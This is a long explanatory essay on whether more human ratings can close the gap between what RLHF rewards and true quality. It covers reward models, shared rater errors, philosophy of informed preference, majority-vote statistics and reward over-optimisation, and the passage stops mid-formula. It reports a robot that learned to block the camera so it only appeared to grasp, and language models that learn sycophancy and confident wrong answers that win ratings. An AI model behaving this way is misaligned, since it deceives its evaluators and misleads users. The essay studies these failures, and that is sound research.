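# Whether More Human Feedback Can Close the Specification Gap

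## What is the specification gap, and why say that raters define it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems produce. Developers show people two or more outputs and ask which is better. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the answers, and train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method suits goals that people recognise easily but struggle to define, such as a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

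The specification gap is the difference between what a training signal rewards and what its designers want. In RLHF, it is the difference between rated preference (what people choose or score highly under the conditions of data collection) and true quality (how good an output is by some stated standard other than the rating, such as a known correct answer). Choosing that standard is itself hard. One argument is that the gap comes from the raters, who cannot see, know or judge everything that matters. A model that learned their ratings perfectly would therefore also learn their mistakes, and collecting more ratings from them would not help.

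### From one choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that later language models followed. The team trained GPT-3, which only continued text, to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so ranking is an efficient way to collect many choices.

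*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a comparison from a public dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The person comparing the answers preferred the Ramaphosa answer (A) to the Zuma answer (B).

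The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives each answer a score r and ties the scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, a person picks A half the time. If A scores two points higher, the probability that they pick A is 0.88. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

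Developers usually build the reward model by replacing the final layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to minimize the average of −log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) over all the comparisons. For the South African pair, this loss is 0.69 when the two answers score equally and 0.13 when A leads by two points, so training pushes the scores apart. After training on enough comparisons, the reward model can also score answers that no person has rated.

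The last stage needs no new human labels. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer. π_start is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and A scores two points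 higher, the trained model gives A about seven times as often as B when β = 1, and about 55 times as often when β = 0.5.

This procedure doesn't record why the person chose A. The data would be the same whether the rater knew the president's name, liked the longer answer or admired its caution.

### What a rating contains

It helps to write the score that a rater gives an output as a sum:

rating = true quality + shared error + random error.

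Random error, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong button, differs from one judgement to the next. Shared error is error that most raters make in the same direction on the same kind of case, such as favouring confident prose. Averaging over many raters shrinks random error towards zero but leaves shared error unchanged.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for random error, which is why the higher-scoring answer in the example wins only 88% of the time. It has no separate term for shared error, so with enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the learned difference r(A) − r(B) approaches the difference in quality plus the difference in shared error. An error that raises both answers equally cancels out, so raters' generosity distorts the learned difference only when it favors some answers over others, such as those in a particular style.

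Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give illustrative figures for this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Suppose a fifth of ratings come from people whose working conditions shift their choices by 15 percentage points towards one kind of answer. The overall preference then shifts by three points. For an evenly matched pair, it moves from 0.50 to 0.53, and a reward model that fits the data exactly gives the favoured answer an extra 0.12 of reward. The two authors hypothesise that distressing work changes what raters reward, but they have not measured the effect. The same arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share, whatever its cause.

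Inconsistency that looks like random noise in real ratings can shift the results in a particular direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied inconsistent annotators in two RLHF datasets. Removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were only random error around a common judgement, the averages should have stayed roughly the same. Ghafouri and colleagues also conclude, more radically, that some responses express no real preference, and that developers ought to establish that a response expresses one before combining it with others.

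### Three gaps, of which one is at issue

Training an AI on human ratings can go wrong at three points. The ratings can differ from the outputs' quality, the reward model's scores can differ from the ratings, and the trained AI can behave in ways that the reward model would not score highly, for instance because it learned a habit that earned reward in training but works badly elsewhere. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) similarly divides the method's weaknesses into problems with the feedback, the reward model and the policy, which is the field's word for the AI in training.

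Two of InstructGPT's failures show why the distinction matters. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the first failure came from a shortage of examples, because few training prompts contained a false premise. They attributed the hedging in the second partly to the ratings. They had instructed the labellers to reward humility about what one knows, so the labellers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. If so, every stage after the rating worked as intended, and the answer was still poor. Ouyang and colleagues expected both faults to shrink if labellers searched for the model's failures and the team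 trained on them. For the hedging, this works only if the labellers give answers like the pumpkin one a low rating.

The gap between ratings and reward model can be large too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports experiments that isolated superficial features of answers and compared models' preferences with people's. The models' preferences differed from those of the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Part of the cause was that the superficial features were unevenly spread between the answers people had chosen and the ones they had rejected, which gave the models a pattern to learn. A slight bias in the ratings can therefore become a larger one in the reward model.

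This second gap is the one that more ratings can most obviously narrow. In the InstructGPT work it was already small by one measure. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose ratings were in their training data and 69.6% of those made by other labellers, while the labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The reward models therefore predicted a labeller's choices nearly as well as another labeller did, at least for outputs like those in the dataset.

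Whether more human feedback can close the specification gap is a question about the distance between ratings and quality, which is hard to see. In InstructGPT's best-known result, labellers preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Labellers who had supplied no training data showed much the same preference. The model had therefore not merely learned the quirks of 40 individuals, though both groups could still share an error. As Casper and colleagues point out, when human approval supplies both the training signal and the test, failures in the two are correlated.

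Other measurements by Ouyang and colleagues are more reassuring. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Training on ratings therefore made the model more truthful, so any serious argument about raters has to be about the error that remains.

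### What raters lack

The most obvious limit on raters is their lack of knowledge. The InstructGPT labellers were told to skip prompts beyond their expertise, but they sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak. They were also judging answers to other people's questions, so they had to guess what those people wanted. Expertise matters more as the work gets harder. For example, Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Perry and colleagues in which people missed security flaws that an AI coding assistant had introduced.

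Raters also run short of time and attention. Companies often pay them by the example, which rewards rushing, and some crowd workers have used chatbots to do their tasks. But more time doesn't always help. In another study in the survey, Saunders and colleagues (2022) gave evaluators unlimited time to check model-written summaries, and the evaluators still missed more than half of the critical errors.

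Sometimes the rater does not see what the AI did. In the 2017 experiments, OpenAI researchers used human judgements of video to train a robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The raters understood the task but could not judge depth well enough from a flat image. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue.

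Cognitive bias is harder to fix with a better picture. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists several biases found in preference data, including prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer disproportionately affects the rater's choice, and a preference for length or certain formatting. Length and formatting are fairly easy to detect. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants to hear, is subtler because the criteria written for raters usually don't address their liking for agreement.

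The remaining limit is that raters can be persuaded. Models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and confidence can earn them better ratings. Unlike fatigue, which doesn't depend on what the AI writes, this limit leads raters to make more mistakes as the AI gets better at persuading.

Casper and colleagues divide such problems into tractable and fundamental ones. They call a problem fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that no longer counts as RLHF. They class carelessness as tractable because better working conditions and quality control reduce it. Raters' harmful biases and opinions are also tractable, since better selection and training can address them, and so is a partial view, since developers can show raters everything that the AI observes. They class the inability to judge difficult work as fundamental because human cognitive capacity is limited.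 They also class as fundamental the problem that raters can be misled, especially when training pushes the AI towards whatever wins approval.

Casper and colleagues rightly call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft. Trying to solve a tractable problem can turn it into a fundamental one. For example, showing a rater the complete record of a long piece of work removes the problem of a partial view, but it may leave the rater with more than anyone has the time or knowledge to read. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that presenting the information comprehensibly may be a challenge.

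### The argument

With these pieces in place, the case for saying that raters define the gap takes four lines:

1. The target of learning in RLHF is what raters would say about an output.
2. What raters would say differs from true quality in regular ways.
3. More ratings give a better estimate of what raters would say.
4. Therefore more ratings reproduce the difference between what raters would say and true quality; they do not remove it.

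Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values. In 2017 OpenAI said its algorithm's performance was "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about what looks correct.

An example from Casper and colleagues illustrates this conclusion. Option A is worth 1, and raters always recognise this. Option B is worth 10, but raters notice its value only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it worthless. Comparisons will therefore favour A 60% of the time. If each rater judges independently and the majority decides, adding raters makes the wrong ranking more likely. With 11 raters, the majority correctly picks B about a quarter of the time, and with 101 raters it does so about 2% of the time.

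Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the argument starkly in 2022, as item 20 in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. The list is on the website of MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded. Yudkowsky writes that "Human raters make systematic errors", which are "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns faithfully from human feedback therefore learns "an unfaithful description of human preferences, with errors that are not random". Yudkowsky adds that the best predictive explanation of people's answers is "one that predicts the systematic errors in our responses", and so correctly assigns higher scores to the cases that cause people to err.

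The argument needs errors to be regular ("compactly describable") as well as shared. A learning system can easily learn a simple rule such as "longer answers win" and apply it to new cases. It could hardly learn thousands of unrelated mistakes except by memorising them, which would give it no basis for making similar mistakes on new cases.

In item 20, Yudkowsky also makes a much stronger claim, that an AI which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the rewards its human operators assign would kill them. This does not follow from the four lines above, which establish only that an error persists. The error could be a preference for long answers or something fatal. The stronger claim needs a further premise about what happens when a very capable system pursues a flawed score as hard as it can.

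The premises can be challenged in different ways. Premise 1, that the target is what raters would say, describes how developers use ratings, and they could use them differently. If developers can model the raters' errors and correct for them, they can treat ratings as evidence about quality instead of its definition. A capable model might also learn the standard its raters were trying to apply without learning their mistakes. Or developers could take the training score from another source and give human ratings a smaller role.

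Premise 2, that raters depart from quality in regular ways, is an empirical claim. Testing it requires comparing the ratings with a standard of quality, then checking whether the error persists with clearer instructions, better raters and AI assistance in judging. Premise 3, that more ratings improve the estimate, is ordinary statistics, though how much they help with quality depends on how much of the error is random. Someone who accepts the whole argument can still ask how much the remaining error matters, which depends on whether training preserves or amplifies it.

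## What is true quality, and how far do ratings fall short of it?

Calling a rating mistaken requires something else to compare it with. Sometimes there is a fact to check, such as whether a summary matches its source. Sometimes nobody can look up the right answer, but the rater would change their mind after learning more, and their better-informed judgment can serve as the standard. Other questions have no settled answer, either because informed people disagree or because the rater had no opinion until someone asked for one. The specification gap means something different in each of these situations, and how well anyone can measure it also varies.

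### Facts that can be checked

An answer key makes the gap fairly easy to measure. Researchers can show raters a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and count how many prefer the incorrect one. Suppose 60 out of 100 do. If the raters were guessing, 60 or more would pick the incorrect answer only about 3% of the time, so they probably share an error. Repeating the test on many questions shows how often the majority is wrong, and sorting the questions by length, tone or subject helps show what misleads raters.

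Research on summaries has found an error of this kind. Benchmarks (standard test sets) for summary accuracy usually count a summary as faithful only if the source document supports every sentence, but most contain only one human verdict per summary. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether the people giving that verdict apply the strict rule or pass a summary that is mostly right.

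The benchmarks had no human labels for individual sentences, so the researchers had five language models mark each sentence as supported (1) or unsupported (0). They then combined each summary's marks by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum applies the strict rule, because a single 0 makes the whole summary 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with one unsupported sentence out of three scores 0.67. On two of the four benchmarks, the mean correlated better with the human verdicts than the minimum did for all five models. The largest difference in correlation was 0.12. On the other two benchmarks, the mean did better for three of the five models.

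Careless marking by the models could produce the same pattern. One wrong 0 drops the minimum to 0 but barely moves the mean, so the mean might match the human raters' scores better even if those raters were strict. To check this, an annotator labelled 492 sentences by hand. Every model's error rate was below the level that the researchers calculated would be needed to explain the result.

The most direct evidence came from rereading summaries that people had called faithful even though all five models had flagged the same sentence or sentences in them. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences against their sources and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. It is less clear how common such summaries are, because they made up 2% of the summaries that people had approved in one benchmark and 40% in another. The benchmarks also collected their labels in different ways, and converting those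 labels to a plain yes or no may account for some of the raters' apparent leniency. In one benchmark, a common fault was website boilerplate in the summary, which is less serious than a false claim.

Still, raters who let a false sentence pass because the sentences around it are true are making a systematic error, which a reward model could easily learn. The model might then overlook a false statement in a long answer that it would penalize heavily in a short one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models trained on such labels may inherit the bias, but they did not train any to test this.

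Confident writing can hide errors too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness. Annotators were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive ones. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues suggest how this happens. Over three rounds, people judged answers from several chatbots on separate criteria, including correctness, relevance and consistency. They often failed to keep the criteria separate, and as the tasks became denser they relied more on how fluent and well organised an answer looked. The study is largely interpretive, so it offers a possible explanation but doesn't show how large the effect is.

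Some early evidence on sycophancy also came from questions with known answers. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed existing preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. That alone doesn't show an error, since users are often right and a good answer will then agree with them. Stronger evidence is that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that sycophancy is "likely driven in part by human preference judgments".

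Answer keys cover only part of quality. Two correct explanations can differ greatly in usefulness, and a reader can reasonably prefer the clearer one. Keys also exist mostly for questions that people can already answer. Except for work that a computer can check, such as a formal proof, researchers are least likely to have a key for the outputs that raters are least able to judge. The errors measured on summaries and common misconceptions are therefore weak evidence of how large the gap is on work that is harder to judge, such as a plan for a ten-year research programme.

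### What a better-informed rater would say

The obvious substitute for an answer key is the verdict the rater would give after learning what they had missed. Philosophers have developed this idea into full-information accounts, on which what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes.

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated, and that milk is hard to digest and would make him feel worse. Clear fluids would help. If asked to compare the two drinks, Lonnie would choose the milk, and so might a thousand other travellers who knew as little about dehydration. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to have the clear fluids.

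Murphy (1999) quotes Railton's definition of a person's good as what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and free of errors in reasoning. Metapsychology's review of *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a collection of Railton's essays, describes a thought experiment involving A, an actual person, and A+, the same person with complete knowledge and unlimited powers of imagination. We ask A+ what he would want A to want, rather than what he wants for himself, because the two may need different things. A+ has no use for an encyclopedia, for instance, but may well want A to consult one.

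In RLHF, the specification gap is the difference between the output a rater chooses and the one their fully informed self would want them to choose. This definition allows for differences in taste. If Lonnie prefers lime to lemon in his water, and full information would not change that, there is no error to correct.

Critics doubt that the fully informed person is a coherent idea. Rosati (1995) calls theories that rely on such a person "Ideal Advisor" accounts. They are meant to give a standard for comparing even very different lives, because the adviser would know what it is like to live each one. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could know this. A description cannot fully convey some experiences, so the adviser would need to live through them, but living one life changes how the next one feels. Someone who has travelled the world cannot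 then experience life in a closed religious community as a person who knows of no alternative would. The adviser could perhaps forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is hard to say how a person in that state would weigh them, or why we should trust the result.

Rosati's own objection is that the adviser may lack authority over the actual person. People's personalities affect what they can take in and what they care about, so someone who had absorbed everything might be a very different person, and the actual person may have no reason to defer to this stranger's wishes. Zhuang (2025) similarly argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that the account either fails to explain why the informed person's wishes should guide the actual person or gives a circular explanation.

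These objections are strongest when the choice is between whole ways of life. They are weaker when a programmer approves a piece of code and then learns that it leaks passwords, because the programmer can see the mistake without becoming a different person. Murphy notes that another full-information theorist, Richard Brandt, required knowledge only of established facts. A modest standard like this is easier to apply to ratings. Researchers can collect a rating, tell the rater a specific fact they did not know, and collect another rating. Similarly, they can wait until the outcome of some advice is known before asking for feedback on it.

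However, a change of verdict measures only the errors that the new facts expose. A rater who learns about the leaked passwords may still overlook a second flaw. The result also depends on who chooses the facts. A one-sided briefing could make the rater's comparison less accurate, even though the rater knows more about one of the options.

### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider informed preferences only a partial solution. An AI might serve what people would want if they knew more or thought harder, but people also change what they want without learning anything. Their tastes drift, they deliberately take up new ways of life, and they adapt to circumstances, including oppressive or addictive ones. When preferences change in these ways, full information cannot settle whether an AI should serve the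 old preference or the new one. If the AI serves whatever the person wants at the moment, it may shift or manipulate those wants.

The researchers also think that preferences contain too little information to serve as the basic material. A preference only ranks one option above another. People form preferences from reasons and from richer concepts such as honesty, beauty or health, which determine how they would judge a new case. Two raters who both chose the Ramaphosa answer, one because it was true and the other because it was long, would disagree about a long, false answer.

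Some choices may have no correct ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who can stay in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equally good. A reward model has to give each option a number, so it imposes an order where the person has none. On this view, there is no true difference in quality for a rating of such a pair to capture.

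Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI with standards suited to its role, which the people affected would have to negotiate and agree on. For a general assistant, these would include respecting a person's values and autonomy, not pretending to know which of two incomparable options is better, and refusing to harm others. The researchers point out that RLHF often works a little like this already, because developers ask labellers whether an answer is truthful, helpful or harmless, rather than what they would want as users. People may enjoy something without thinking it is right. In one of the researchers' hypothetical examples, most people say they would enjoy an AI that generates copyrighted short stories, but this doesn't show that they think it should do so, all things considered.

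Railton makes a similar distinction in discussing the philosopher David Hume's "sensible knave", who breaks promises and steals when doing so benefits him. The knave can correctly judge that his conduct is unjust and not care. In the same way, a labeller can recognise that an answer is truthful and still dislike it.

If the target of learning is truthfulness rather than what raters would say, ratings are evidence about that target, and a perfectly sincere rating can be wrong. The gap between ratings and true quality then has a clear meaning, even where full-information accounts cannot easily define it. But somebody still has to judge whether a particular answer meets the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training assistants to comply with human judgements about ideal assistance, and they acknowledge that, without a formal theory of moral and practical reasoning, there is no general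 way to check an AI's reasoning except against "often fallible human judgments". A better target therefore clarifies what ratings are for but does not remove raters' mistakes in applying the standard.

Few researchers in the field seem to have addressed the question. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in for them.

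### Questions with no settled answer

When informed people disagree, developers commonly treat the majority's answer as correct and the rest as noise. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on how people label data, criticises this practice. One study in the review found that annotators were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group. Others found that men's perceptions of street safety did not capture the risks women experienced. A majority vote on a street's safety would therefore depend on how many men and women the developers had hired.

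Some disagreements between raters don't reflect different perspectives. Some people rate carelessly, and Munir and colleagues also describe workers in insecure jobs who give the answers they think the client wants, to avoid losing pay. But where perspectives do differ, the size of the gap depends on whose judgement counts. Developers must first decide that, or decide to keep several judgements separate, and collecting more data cannot settle the choice.

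A rater may also have no view to report. Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum according to how much they reveal about the rater's values. Non-attitudes, at one end, are answers that people give without holding an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The idea goes back to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. Constructed preferences, further along, are ones that people put together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. These carry some information, but they can change with the wording. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. Genuine preferences, at the far end, remain fairly stable over time and across wordings.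 The researchers treat failures of the rating process, such as a rater misunderstanding the task, as a separate category.

Their diagnostics test for this stability. A developer can ask the same question again later, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask several questions about the same value. The researchers applied the first two tests to existing datasets in which people scored items on a 100-point scale.

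Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, in which one person scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to an exchange in which the user said hello and the AI offered to help. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as failures of the process and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the figures do not mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also relied on judgement about whether the content gave someone a plausible basis for a preference.

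PluriHarms contains people's ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI are. Some of the requests mean the same thing but use different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons between such requests, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, a person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

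In this dataset, removing the least consistent people reverses the majority's harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Removing them generally raises harm ratings, because less consistent people tended to rate content as less harmful (the correlation between a person's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65). Screening people in advance would be difficult, because their demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted very little of the inconsistency.

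Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the ratings towards permissiveness. But part of the correlation may come from the scale, because a person who rates almost everything 100 will look very consistent whether or not they have thought about it. PluriHarms also has no answer key for harm, so we can see from the 18.6% figure how much the verdict depends on who is included, but not which verdict is right. The researchers leave open whether filtering the ratings would produce a better reward model.

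Their tests can also miss stable misunderstandings. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If both answer consistently, their disagreement will look like a difference in values even though they are answering different questions. The tests can miss shared errors for the same reason, since repeating a question exposes only random error. Raters who consistently mistake confidence for accuracy would appear to have a firm preference.

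### Flattery and the missing answer key

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines what the researchers call social sycophancy, in which an AI endorses a user's actions or self-image. The researchers say that requests for personal advice have no ground truth, so they used other people's judgements as a proxy. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, 11 language models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

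The researchers then tested how people rate such answers. In one experiment, 804 participants each read one of four conflicts from the forum and imagined being the person who had posted it. Some then read GPT-4o's original reply, which said that the person was not in the wrong. Others read a version in a similar style that followed the community's reasoning and said that the person was in the wrong. Participants who read the flattering reply rated its quality 9% higher on average. They were also more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

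In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The flattering AI again scored 9% higher for quality, and participants said they were 13% more likely to use it again. *Science* later published an expanded study with 2,405 participants across three experiments. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, people rated flattering answers between 9% and 15% higher. When participants were asked to write to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received a critical response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one.

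Because the researchers assigned the responses at random, the experiments give good evidence that agreement raises ratings. The two designs provide different evidence about whether those higher ratings are mistaken. In the experiment with forum posts, participants favoured an answer that contradicted the community's verdict, which is evidence of a shared error to the extent that the community was right. The community's members may share errors too, and Cheng and colleagues note that the human responses in their study probably reflect American norms.

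In the live conversations, nobody established who had been at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous ones. They instructed the critical AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so they had good reason to rate this AI lower. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer an AI that takes their side to one that condemns them, but not how often they would prefer flattery to an accurate assessment, which is the comparison that matters for the specification gap.

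Participants were also judging advice about themselves, or imagining that they were. Paid labellers usually judge answers to other people's questions, so they have less reason to welcome flattery. The result applies most directly to feedback from users, such as thumbs-up ratings in chatbots.

Some evidence suggests that better-informed raters might decide differently. Participants described the flattering AI as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one, so many seem not to have noticed the flattery. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may like flattery less once they can see it. They did not test this by asking participants to rate the same conversation again after hearing the other person's side of the conflict.

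## Does collecting more ratings remove the error?

Suppose that n people independently rate the same answer, and a developer takes the mean of their ratings as an estimate of its true quality. Statisticians split the expected squared distance between that estimate and the truth into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance / n.

Bias is the error that the ratings share. Variance comes from random error and measures how widely individual ratings scatter around their average. Averaging n ratings divides the variance by n but leaves the bias unchanged.

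Suppose an essay's true quality is 60 out of 100, but its confident tone leads raters to give it 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. A single rating then has a mean squared error of 10² + 20² = 500, or a typical error of about 22 points. Averaging 100 ratings lowers the mean squared error to 104 and the typical error to 10.2 points. Averaging 10,000 ratings lowers the typical error only to 10.0 points.

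Extra raters also make the wrong answer look more certain. The usual 95% confidence interval narrows from about 66–74 with 100 raters to 69.6–70.4 with 10,000, and neither interval contains the correct answer, 60.

### A hundred questions

Comparisons behave a little differently from scores, because a majority vote is either right or wrong. Suppose there are 100 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. On 80 of them, each rater independently picks the better answer with probability 0.8. On the other 20, the worse answer's appeal fools most people, and each rater picks the better one with probability 0.3.

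On average, one rater gets 64 of the easy questions and 6 of the hard ones right, or 70 in total. If five people vote, the majority is right when at least three pick the better answer. This happens 94% of the time on the easy questions and 16% on the hard ones, for an average of about 78.6 right answers in total.

| Raters per question | Correct on the 80 easy questions | Correct on the 20 hard questions | Total correct out of 100 |
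|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70 |
| 5 | 94% | 16% | 78.6 |
| 13 | 99% | 6% | 80.7 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80 |

The total peaks at 13 raters and then declines. By that point the majority gets almost every easy question right, so adding raters mostly removes the occasional lucky correct answer on a hard question.

Extra raters helped on most questions and raised the total, but on the 20 hard questions accuracy fell from 30% to zero. A developer who saw only the totals would miss that drop. Training on individual choices instead of majority votes doesn't avoid the problem. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 30% chance of winning means that the better answer scores about 0.85 lower than the worse one, since ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85. More comparisons let the reward model estimate that gap more precisely.

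The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. If each juror independently reaches the right verdict with the same probability, and that probability is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the jury grows. If the probability is below one half, the majority's accuracy falls toward zero. Casper and colleagues' example, in which raters notice an option's value only 40% of the time, falls under the second case.

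Applying the theorem to raters' average accuracy overstates the score in the example, because the raters' mistakes are concentrated on the same 20 questions. The true score is 78.6 with five raters and 80 with a large number, but using the 70% average would give about 84 and nearly 100. The 20 questions can't be identified from the votes. About 80% of raters agree on the better answer to an easy question and about 70% agree on the worse answer to a hard one, so both seem to have a clear winner.

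### What more ratings do remove

More ratings average out random error. They also dilute personal quirks, as long as they come from more people. A thousand more ratings from one person who dislikes bullet points will only make that dislike clearer.

More ratings also make the reward model better at predicting people's choices. Liu and colleagues describe the standard result that, when the assumed model of preferences is correct, the error in its estimated parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many comparisons halve the error. This guarantee is about how well the model describes the choices, including any error the raters share.

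Choosing more informative comparisons doesn't necessarily help with shared error either. Liu and colleagues review methods that ask raters about the pairs expected to improve the reward model most. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for a given difference between two answers' features, the information from a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater picks the first answer. A comparison is therefore most informative when raters split evenly, and about a fifth as informative when 95% of them choose the same answer, whether they are right or wrong. A system that selects comparisons this way will tend to skip those that raters get wrong almost unanimously.

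The best-known experiment on how much data a reward model needs is in OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model scored pairs of answers, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

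One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. As n increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. The researchers call this over-optimisation. The gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are numbers fitted to the results. α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the small model's mistakes eat into the gain. The curve peaks at d = α/2β with a score of α²/4β, so halving β would double the best achievable score.

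More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance at predicting the labels. Training a reward model on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but training it on four times as many different comparisons improved the score substantially.

The timing of data collection may also matter. As training changes the language model, its answers drift away from the ones that people rated, and the reward model becomes less reliable. Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting fresh comparisons in k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score, under simplifying assumptions that they did not test.

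These results concern the gap between a reward model and its labels. The gold score stands in for the rater's opinion, and the experiment had no separate measure of quality. If the gold model overrated long answers, a small model that also overrated them would count as accurate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labellers can choose answers that only appear to match what they want, and that the experiment does not cover the over-optimisation that results.

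Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one. They find that the best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

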